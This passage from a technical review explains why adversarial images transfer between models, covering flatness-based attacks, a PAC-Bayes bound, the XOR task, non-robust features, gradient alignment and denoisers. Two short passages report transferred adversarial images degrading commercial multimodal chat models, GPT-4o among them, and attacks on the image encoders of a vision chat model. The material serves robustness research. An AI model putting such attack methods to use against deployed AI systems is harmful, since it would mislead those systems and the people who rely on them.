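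Plots of the average loss of 32 adversarial examples along random directions show that, on the source models, GGS's examples had flat neighbourhoods and a higher loss than PGN's. On the target models, GGS had the highest loss of the attacks compared. GGS may therefore simply produce examples that lie deeper in the adversarial region.

GGS's performance counts against the idea that an attack should guard against the worst point nearby. RAP, PGN and NCS all check points in the direction of lower loss near the example, whereas GGS samples towards higher loss and still transferred better than RAP and PGN. Sampling this way may give a direction that stays useful over a longer distance, which would fit the gradient explanation better than the region explanation.

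In the same study, Niu and colleagues combined three source models to make adversarial examples and tested them on five commercial chat models that accept images, including GPT-4o. The chat models classified 79.2% of the clean photographs correctly on average. Their accuracy fell to 74.7% under momentum, 65.5% under RAP, 56.8% under PGN and 47.5% under GGS. The ranking on ordinary classifiers carried over to these much larger models trained for other purposes, although GGS improved on PGN by less than PGN improved on momentum.

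### Flatness in a bound on transfer

Qiu and colleagues acknowledged that they had little theory to explain why flatness should help. In *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) derived an upper limit on how poorly an adversarial example can perform on unseen models, with flatness as one of several terms.

They use a loss $\ell$ that is *low* when the attack succeeds, which is why they look for flat minima where the other papers look for flat maxima. The source models are independent draws from a distribution $P_S$, and the target model comes from another distribution, $P_T$. The theory assumes that both can be written as distributions over the weights of one common architecture. Let $R_S$ and $R_T$ be an example's average loss over the two distributions. Then

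$$R_T(x')=R_S(x')+\big[R_T(x')-R_S(x')\big].$$

The bracket is the transfer gap. The simplest version of the theory assumes that $\ell$ lies between 0 and 1, and limits the gap by

$$D=\sup_{z\in\mathcal X_r}\big|R_T(z)-R_S(z)\big|,$$

where $\mathcal X_r$ contains every image within the budget whose average loss on the source distribution is at most $r$. This discrepancy is the largest difference between source and target for any example that works well on the source. Nobody can calculate it without knowing the target distribution.

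The attacker also has only $K$ source models, so even $R_S$ is unknown. Zheng and colleagues treat the adversarial example as the thing being trained and the source models as its training data. A standard result in learning theory (a PAC-Bayes bound) then limits how far the average loss over the whole distribution can exceed the average over the sample. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the combined result is

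$$R_T(x')\;\le\;\max_{\|e\|_2\le\rho}\hat R_S(x'+e)\;+\;D\;+\;\varepsilon_K,$$

where $\hat R_S$ is the average loss on the $K$ source models and $\varepsilon_K$ allows for the limited sample. The maximum equals the loss at $x'$ plus the sharpness, the largest increase in loss within distance $\rho$.

Suppose the source loss is 0.05, the sharpness 0.05 and the discrepancy 0.60. Ignoring $\varepsilon_K$, the limit is 0.70. A perfectly flat neighbourhood would lower it only to 0.65, while removing the discrepancy would lower it to 0.10. So flatness can't guarantee transfer when the source and target differ a lot. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a ResNet-50 source and a transformer target.

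The bound uses flatness because the sample of source models is limited, and an example that works on those models may not work on others from the same distribution. $D$ accounts for all of the difference between source and target. In this version, the step involving $D$ is close to a restatement, because the target loss can never exceed the source loss by more than the largest possible difference between them.

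The limit is also very loose. $\varepsilon_K$ has $K-1$ in its denominator, so with a single source model, as in the usual test, it is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. With images of 299 by 299 pixels, a budget of 16/255 and $\rho$ also 16/255, the attacker would need about 47,000 source models to bring $\varepsilon_K$ below 1, the largest possible loss. With $\rho=1$, a few hundred would be enough, but the worst point within that distance is much more likely to defeat the attack. Both counts come from putting these values into the printed formula.

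An upper limit doesn't rank examples either, because one example can have a smaller upper limit than another and still transfer less often. The theorem therefore gives a reason to prefer flat examples but doesn't predict the correlation that Qiu and colleagues found.

Zheng and colleagues based an attack on the theory. It uses a varied set of source models and computes a separate reverse perturbation for each. They report that it outperformed 23 earlier attacks, and that both the variety of models and the flatness contributed.

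### Flat in the image or flat in the weights

Flatness can also refer to a model's weights. RAP holds the weights fixed and changes the image. Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023), in *Going Further*, studied how much the training loss rises when the images stay fixed and the source model's weights $w$ change:

$$\max_{\|e\|_2\le\rho}L(w+e)-L(w).$$

The slope of a model's score with respect to the image is different from its slope with respect to the weights. In a linear model, the score is $w^\top x$, so the slope with respect to the image $x$ is $w$, and the slope with respect to the weights $w$ is $x$. Halving the weights halves the slope with respect to the image but leaves the slope with respect to the weights unchanged.

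Flatness with respect to a model's parameters is easy to confuse with flatness with respect to the input image. Niu and colleagues define a flat maximum as a place where small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss, but in their attack and plots they change the image instead.

Flatness in the weights has a more obvious connection to transfer, since another model is, loosely speaking, the source model with different weights. Gubri and colleagues built on the finding that a source model often produces more transferable examples if its training stops early. On CIFAR-10, transfer peaked just after the learning rate dropped, as sharpness in the weights fell. They moved the drop to five different points in training, and the peak moved with it, though it was smaller for the earliest drop. With a constant learning rate there was no peak.

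They then trained source models with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which at each step looks for the nearby weights with the highest loss and reduces the loss there. Transfer was best with $\rho=0.3$, an unusually wide neighbourhood compared with the original 0.05. Better accuracy doesn't explain this, since a ResNet-18 trained this way on ImageNet classified 67.9% of clean images correctly, down from 69.8% with ordinary training.

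The table gives transfer rates from 2023, averaged over ten ImageNet targets, for a ResNet-50 source and a budget of 4/255.

| Attack | Ordinary source model | Source trained with wide SAM |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain iterated attack | 17.8 | 48.8 |
| Momentum | 26.8 | 59.6 |
| Variance tuning | 24.9 | 59.4 |
| RAP | 26.2 | 56.2 |
| Random resizing | 47.0 | 72.5 |

Changing how the source model was trained raised every rate by 25 to 35 points. RAP improved on the plain attack by about 8 points with either source model. The two kinds of flatness therefore seem to help separately. Gubri and colleagues concluded that SAM makes the source model's representations less specific, while RAP keeps the example from fitting one model too closely.

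The benefit of RAP may not come from flatness, though. Momentum, which doesn't look for flat neighbourhoods, did slightly better than RAP with both source models, and did so again at budgets of 2/255 and 8/255. RAP's clear lead over momentum in the tests by Qiu and colleagues and by Niu and colleagues was at 16/255, so it may depend on a large budget.

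## Models that share few adversarial directions

Averaging gradients and searching for flat neighbourhoods can help only if the source and target share adversarial directions. In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues built a task on which two vulnerable models share almost none. They were testing the pessimistic hypothesis that adversarial examples made on one model will transfer to another if both models are accurate and easy to fool directly.

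### Two pixels that stop transfer

A linear model and a quadratic model were trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and both were over 98% accurate. The quadratic model scores an image by $x^\top Ax+b$, so it has a weight for the product of every pair of pixels. When a single gradient step moved each image by a Euclidean distance of 4, more than 60% of the adversarial examples transferred between the two models.

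The researchers then altered two pixels, $p$ and $q$, at the centre of every image. The two pixels had opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s. This is an XOR pattern, in which the sign of $pq$ determines the class but the sign of either pixel alone gives no information about it.

A linear model can only add $w_pp+w_qq$ to its score. If each pixel is positive as often as negative in both classes, no choice of weights makes this sum useful, so the linear model cannot use the pattern. The quadratic model can use it because it has a weight for $pq$.

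Both models were still easy to fool. An ordinary gradient step fooled the linear model, and a change of sign at the centre fooled the quadratic one. Neither perturbation worked on the other model, so an attacker had to combine them to fool both. Tramèr and colleagues describe the attack on the centre as flipping the sign of the two pixels, but flipping both would leave $pq$ unchanged, so the attack must flip only one.

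Small adversarial regions can't explain this result, because the linear model's region is a half-space and the quadratic model's contains nearly every image in which $pq$ has the wrong sign. The two regions also overlap, since the combined perturbation lies in both, but an attack on one model isn't designed to move an image into the overlap. In the bound that Zheng and colleagues derived, the discrepancy between source and target outweighs everything else in this case.

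A noise test on the source model would not detect the problem either. The linear model ignores the pattern, so its boundary, and therefore the noise tolerance of its adversarial examples, should be about the same with and without the altered pixels. The examples stop transferring because the quadratic model has changed.

Tramèr and colleagues also considered two models trained on separate halves of the input features. A perturbation made for one would change features that the other doesn't use. Examples made on a third model that uses all the features should still transfer to both. The XOR task is more realistic because both models receive the same pixels, but it is still artificial, and the researchers left open whether any natural dataset behaves this way.

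### Transfer that follows from the data

On the unaltered digits, the same researchers found a perturbation that needs no source model. It moves every image towards the average image of the other class. With labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, let

$$\delta=\tfrac12\big(\mathbb E[x\mid y=+1]-\mathbb E[x\mid y=-1]\big),\qquad r=-\epsilon\,y\,\frac{\delta}{\|\delta\|_2}.$$

This works on linear models because of how the perturbation changes the margin $y(w^\top x+b)$, which is positive when the model is right. With equally common classes, the average margin is $w^\top\delta$. The perturbation lowers every margin by $\epsilon\,w^\top\delta/\|\delta\|_2$, so at $\epsilon=\|\delta\|_2$ the average margin is zero for any weights with $w^\top\delta>0$. If the two class averages are close together, the same small perturbation can therefore reduce the average margin of every accurate linear model to zero.

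For other models, Tramèr and colleagues wrote the score as $w^\top\phi(x)+b$, where $\phi$ turns the image into features and a linear layer classifies them. In a neural network, $\phi$ is everything before the last layer. Let $\delta_\phi$ be half the difference between the class averages in feature space. The perturbation changes the features by

$$\phi(x+r)-\phi(x)=\alpha\,\delta_\phi+\beta\,\delta_\phi^{\perp},$$

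where $\delta_\phi^\perp$ is perpendicular to $\delta_\phi$ and has the same length. The perturbation should still work if most of the movement is towards the other class, which makes $-y\alpha$ large, and little of it is sideways, which keeps $\beta$ small. If $\Delta$ is the cosine between $w$ and $\delta_\phi$, the theorem requires

$$\mathbb E[-y\alpha]\;\ge\;1+\frac{1-\Delta}{\Delta}\,\mathbb E|\beta|.$$

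It also requires $\Delta$ to be much larger than the model's error rate. It then guarantees only that the perturbation fools the model with a probability above zero.

The proof contains a mistake. It assumes that the cosine between $w$ and the sideways direction is at most $1-\Delta$, but for perpendicular directions the limit is $\sqrt{1-\Delta^2}$, which is larger. With the correct limit, the factor in front of $\mathbb E|\beta|$ rises from 0.96 to 1.69 for the quadratic model and from 0.47 to 1.08 for the fully connected network. Tramèr and colleagues reported that both models satisfy the printed condition, which doesn't settle whether they satisfy the stricter one. Their measured accuracies don't depend on the proof:

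| Model for 3s and 7s | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy after a shift of length 4 | Cosine $\Delta$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 |

The convolutional network has the highest cosine but is affected least, because its features preserve the direction of the shift too poorly to meet even the printed condition. On the Android malware data, changing fewer than 10 of 1,000 features on average cut the linear model's accuracy to 65% and a neural network's to 72%.

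The XOR pattern breaks the conditions for transfer, but the class averages of $p$ and $q$ remain zero if the signs are balanced. The class-mean shift therefore doesn't change either pixel. But in the quadratic model's feature space, the product $pq$ now separates the classes, so $\delta_\phi$ points largely along a feature that the shift doesn't change. Transfer between the same two kinds of model can therefore be almost guaranteed on one dataset and absent on another.

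### Fragile features

The XOR product is a simple case of what Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) called a non-robust feature in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They defined a feature as any function $f$ of the input. It is useful if it correlates with the label, so that $\mathbb E[y f(x)]>0$. It is robust if it remains useful under the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\min_{r}\,y f(x+r)\Big]>0.$$

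Fragile features help a model classify clean images, but an attacker can reverse them. If two models learn the same fragile features from the data, a perturbation that reverses those features fools both models.

To test whether adversarial perturbations contain such features, they used a targeted attack, with a Euclidean budget of 0.5, to alter CIFAR-10 photographs so that a network assigned each one a wrong class. They then relabelled the altered photographs with those wrong classes. To a person, the new training set was full of errors, such as a clear picture of a dog labelled "cat".

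A fresh network trained on this set alone scored 63.3% on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs when the wrong classes were random, against 10% for guessing. In a harder version, all images of a given class received the same wrong label, so a network that learned what dogs look like would call every dog a cat. The network still scored 43.7%. The tiny perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that predict the classes of natural images.

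In a comparison of five architectures, those that learned more from perturbations made on a ResNet-50 were also easier to fool with adversarial examples transferred from ResNet-50. The sample is small, and an architecture's similarity to ResNet-50 could increase both how much it learns from the perturbations and how easily it is fooled.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer between models. Networks trained on these examples learned nothing useful about natural images. This result counts against the claim that all adversarial examples are features, but it supports the connection between features and transfer, because the examples that failed to transfer also lacked useful patterns.

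The feature account explains why adversarial regions might overlap, which is compatible with the shared-region hypothesis. If two models use the same fragile feature, images in which that feature is reversed lie in both models' adversarial regions. The two accounts differ over the role of region size. On the feature account, transfer depends on which feature the perturbation changes, so even an example deep inside a large region will not transfer if the target model doesn't use that feature.

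### Gradient alignment and model complexity

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019) explained transfer through the two models' gradients in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*. Let $g_s$ be the source's gradient at an image and $g_t$ the target's. An attacker with a Euclidean budget $\epsilon$ uses the perturbation $r=\epsilon g_s/\|g_s\|_2$. To a first approximation, the target's loss then rises by

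$$g_t^\top r=\epsilon\,\|g_t\|_2\,\cos(g_s,g_t).$$

The length of the source's gradient cancels out, so transfer depends on how sensitive the target is and how well the two gradients align.

They added a third quantity, how much the source model's loss would vary if it were trained on different samples of data. When this variability is high, the attack direction computed from the source partly reflects chance features of its training data. In tests from 2019 on handwritten digits and Android malware, source models made simpler by stronger regularisation generally produced more transferable examples, and less regularised targets were easier to fool. The smoothing experiments of Wu and colleagues fit this pattern, since averaging the source's gradient removes detail that other models don't share.

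Gradient alignment describes locally how two models' adversarial regions overlap. If both decision boundaries are flat, the regions are half-spaces, and the angle between the gradients is the angle between the boundaries. The XOR task is the extreme case of poor alignment, where the gradients are nearly perpendicular and a perturbation made against one model barely changes the other's score. Fragile features can explain alignment, because models that rely on the same features have gradients that point along them.

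But the formula also shows why noise tolerance on the source might predict little. For a flat boundary and a fixed budget, tolerance depends on the clean image's distance from the source's boundary, and the formula for the target's loss doesn't include that distance.

### Recent measurements and what they count

Recent studies have measured transfer between many more pairs of models, with very different results. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang and colleagues compared four ordinary ImageNet classifiers with four adversarially trained ones. Yu, Xu and Ghamisi (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*, attacked models that compare two aerial or satellite images of the same place to identify where and how the land cover changed.

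In *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) tested one network's CIFAR-10 adversarial examples on eight other networks. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) made the largest comparison, running nine attacks on 181 models, in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*.

| Study | Max-norm budget | What the transfer figure measures |
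|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 4/255 in the main test | Share of images the target gets wrong, using only images that all models first got right |
| Yu and colleagues | 2/255 for each of the two images | Relative fall in the target's F-score, which combines precision and recall |
| Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues | None stated for the transfer test | Share of the source's errors that the target also makes |
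| Fenaux and colleagues | 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 4/255 on ImageNet | Fall in the target's accuracy |

A rate of 5% in one row and 90% in another may therefore say more about the measure than about the models.

### Sensitivity that adversarial training aligns

Wang and colleagues took each classifier's gradient at a clean image and replaced every entry with its sign, +1 or −1, or with 0 if its magnitude was below $10^{-5}$. They then computed the cosine between two models' sign maps and averaged it over 100 images.

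The similarity was close to zero between ordinary classifiers, and between ordinary and adversarially trained ones. It was consistently positive between adversarially trained classifiers, even when their architectures differed. The maps of the adversarially trained classifiers were concentrated on the objects in the images, while those of ordinary classifiers looked like noise.

Most attacks did not transfer, even though the similarity was positive. Plain PGD at 4/255 transferred between adversarially trained classifiers 5.8% of the time on average. Even direct attacks on these classifiers succeeded only 14.2% to 42.0% of the time, and dividing by those rates gives a normalised transfer rate of 10% to 32%, with a mean of about 18%. PGD fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 every time, but those attacks transferred to the other ordinary classifiers 2.8% of the time.

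Robust models may share more weaknesses than ordinary models because adversarial training leaves them fewer features to choose from, while ordinary models can reach the same accuracy by using many different fragile patterns. This overlap complicates the feature account, since adversarial training discourages models from using fragile features and so might be expected to reduce the weaknesses they share.

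Ordinary classifiers can still share adversarial directions even when their similarity is near zero. OPS, the attack that combines random perturbations with image transformations, transferred from the same ResNet-50 to the other ordinary classifiers 14.3% of the time with a budget of 4/255 and 71.9% with 16/255. PGD transferred only 6.2% of the time at 16/255, so the larger budget isn't enough by itself to fool these models. Averaging over many altered copies of an image can evidently find directions that the gradient at the clean image misses.

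The formula for gradient alignment shows that even a very small similarity can matter. A perturbation that changes every colour value by 16/255 has a Euclidean length of about 24. If the target's boundary is flat and 0.25 away, the perturbation crosses it as long as its cosine with the boundary's normal is at least 0.01, out of a maximum of 1. If each value changes by only 4/255, the cosine must be at least about 0.04.

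PGD examples made on an adversarially trained Swin-B, a type of transformer, fooled the four ordinary classifiers 78.5% of the time at 16/255, even though the similarity between the two groups was near zero.

### Robust sources and ordinary targets

Transfer is also asymmetric, which no similarity score can capture because similarity is the same in both directions. With PGD at 4/255, 5.6% of attacks transferred from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to an ordinary one, but only 0.4% transferred the other way. The gradient alignment formula can account for this because it includes the target's sensitivity as a separate factor. An ordinary target has a large gradient and a nearby decision boundary, so even weak alignment may be enough to fool it.

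Fenaux and colleagues also found that it matters whether the source is defended, but the best choice depends on the target. Against undefended targets, undefended sources reduced accuracy by 49.2 percentage points more than the best defended source on CIFAR-10, and by 25.1 points more on ImageNet. Against defended targets, even the least effective defended source reduced accuracy more than the undefended ones, though only by 4.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 points on ImageNet.

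These results seem to conflict with Swin-B's success against ordinary classifiers, but the two studies used different attacks and budgets. Wang and colleagues compared plain PGD at 16/255. Fenaux and colleagues used half or a quarter of that budget and averaged over existing attacks designed to transfer from undefended sources. A robust source may help a basic attack more than an attack that already smooths the gradient, but neither study isolates this effect.

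Fenaux and colleagues found that the robustness of the defended source model made little difference to transfer. They ranked the defended models by how well they resisted a strong direct attack, and used the least robust, the median and the most robust as sources.

### A noise probe for purifiers

Some of the models that Wang and colleagues tested have no usable gradient, such as purifiers that compress an image before classifying it. For these they used random noise, shifting each colour value by +16/255 or −16/255 at random. They repeated this five times and recorded how each of the purifier's output values changed. An output value scored 0 if it never changed by more than 2/255 and −1 if it always moved in the same direction regardless of the noise. All others scored +1, meaning they were sensitive.

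Similarity was positive for all pairs of purifiers and high for many. But this noise test shows where a purifier is sensitive, not which perturbation would exploit it. Two purifiers that respond to noise at every pixel would have perfectly similar maps even if they responded in opposite ways. This measure therefore can't be compared with the one for classifiers, which keeps the direction of the gradient.

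The high transfer between purifiers, 80.4% on average, may also be due to their shared classifier, since every purifier passed its output to the same ResNet-50. But a shared classifier isn't enough for high transfer. Attacks made on a simple averaging filter succeeded against DiffPure, a diffusion-based purifier, only 7.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% for attacks made on a lightweight diffusion purifier.

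Wang and colleagues found similar sharing in a chat model that answers questions about images. They kept the language model fixed and changed only the image encoder. Attacks made on the ordinary CLIP encoder succeeded against three robust encoders at most 0.6% of the time. Attacks made on one robust encoder succeeded against another 6.0% to 11.8% of the time, which is 43% to 91% as often as a direct attack on the same target. All four encoders have the same architecture, so architecture alone can't explain the difference.

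### Families of architectures

The gap between source and target models is largest in change detection. Yu and colleagues used PGD to attack six models, two from each of three architecture families. On average across four datasets, the attack cut the source model's F-score by 88.11% but the other models' F-scores by only 4.43%.

Moving the two images by at most one pixel in each direction reduced the score by about 2.1%, roughly half the reduction from a transferred attack. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5/255 reduced it by 0.05% or less, but such noise is also a much shorter vector than a perturbation that uses the full budget.

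Attacks transferred better than average within two pairs of related models. Two of the transformers use the same image encoder, and attacks between them reduced the score by 26.59% in one direction and 12.76% in the other. For the two models built on Mamba, a newer architecture that processes an image as a sequence, the reductions were 10.34% and 11.54%. These four results average 15.3%, while the other 26 average 2.8%. Attacks between the two convolutional models, which have different encoders, had barely any effect.

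Related encoders may produce aligned gradients, but Yu and colleagues did not measure alignment. They also tested only plain PGD at a small budget, which transfers poorly between ordinary photograph classifiers too. They warn that stronger transfer attacks might do better, so the low average transfer doesn't show that the models' adversarial regions are separate.

The figures from Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues appear to show the opposite. Their source model was an adversarially trained ResNet-18, and they attacked it with a second network trained to produce a perturbation for each image. Of the images that the source model misclassified after the attack, four other ResNets also misclassified 82% to 91%, and four vision transformers misclassified 73% to 81%.

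The targets misclassified 43% to 58% of all the perturbed images, so their errors would overlap substantially with the source's even if the two were unrelated. The ResNet with the most overlap misclassified 90.8% of the perturbed images that the source got wrong, compared with 57.7% of all the perturbed images. For the transformer with the least overlap, the figures were 72.6% and 46.5%. Some overlap must also come from images that are hard to classify even when clean. The source misclassified 7.6% of the clean images, and if those errors persisted under attack, they make up about 30% of its errors on the perturbed images.

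The wrong labels are better evidence that related models share more of their adversarial regions. When source and target were both wrong, the ResNets gave the source's wrong label 52% to 63% of the time, and the transformers did so 43% to 46% of the time. Models that share adversarial regions in the strict sense should give the same wrong label. By that standard, even two ResNet-18s share only part of their regions.

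### Denoisers for images and speech

Outside classification, *Adversarial Transferability in Deep Denoising Models* (Ning, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports much stronger transfer between networks that remove noise from images. Perturbations made on one denoiser also made others fail, including convolutional networks and transformers. The paper describes the adversarial regions as connected and aligned with the Gaussian noise that the networks learn to remove.

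One plausible reason is that denoising leaves little room for different solutions. For a given set of images and noise level, a single function minimises the average squared error. It maps each noisy image to the average of the clean images that could have produced it, weighted by how likely each is to be the original. Well-trained denoisers all approximate this function, whereas classifiers can agree on labels with very different scores and gradients. This explanation remains a conjecture, because models with similar outputs on typical inputs can still have different gradients.

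Adversarial examples don't always transfer between models that do the same task. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Thomas and colleagues (2025) attacked four speech denoisers with noise that listeners could hardly hear. The attacks could turn a model's output into gibberish, but they barely transferred to the other models.

The two studies differ in most of the ways that affect transfer rates. Background noise in speech comes from many sources and has no single distribution comparable to Gaussian noise. The speech attack also limited its changes based on human hearing, which allows more change at some moments and frequencies than at others, so it may have had to use details specific to one model. Finally, an image denoiser counts as damaged when its output loses quality, but the speech attack had to make speech unintelligible, a much larger failure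 that a partly transferred perturbation would not cause.
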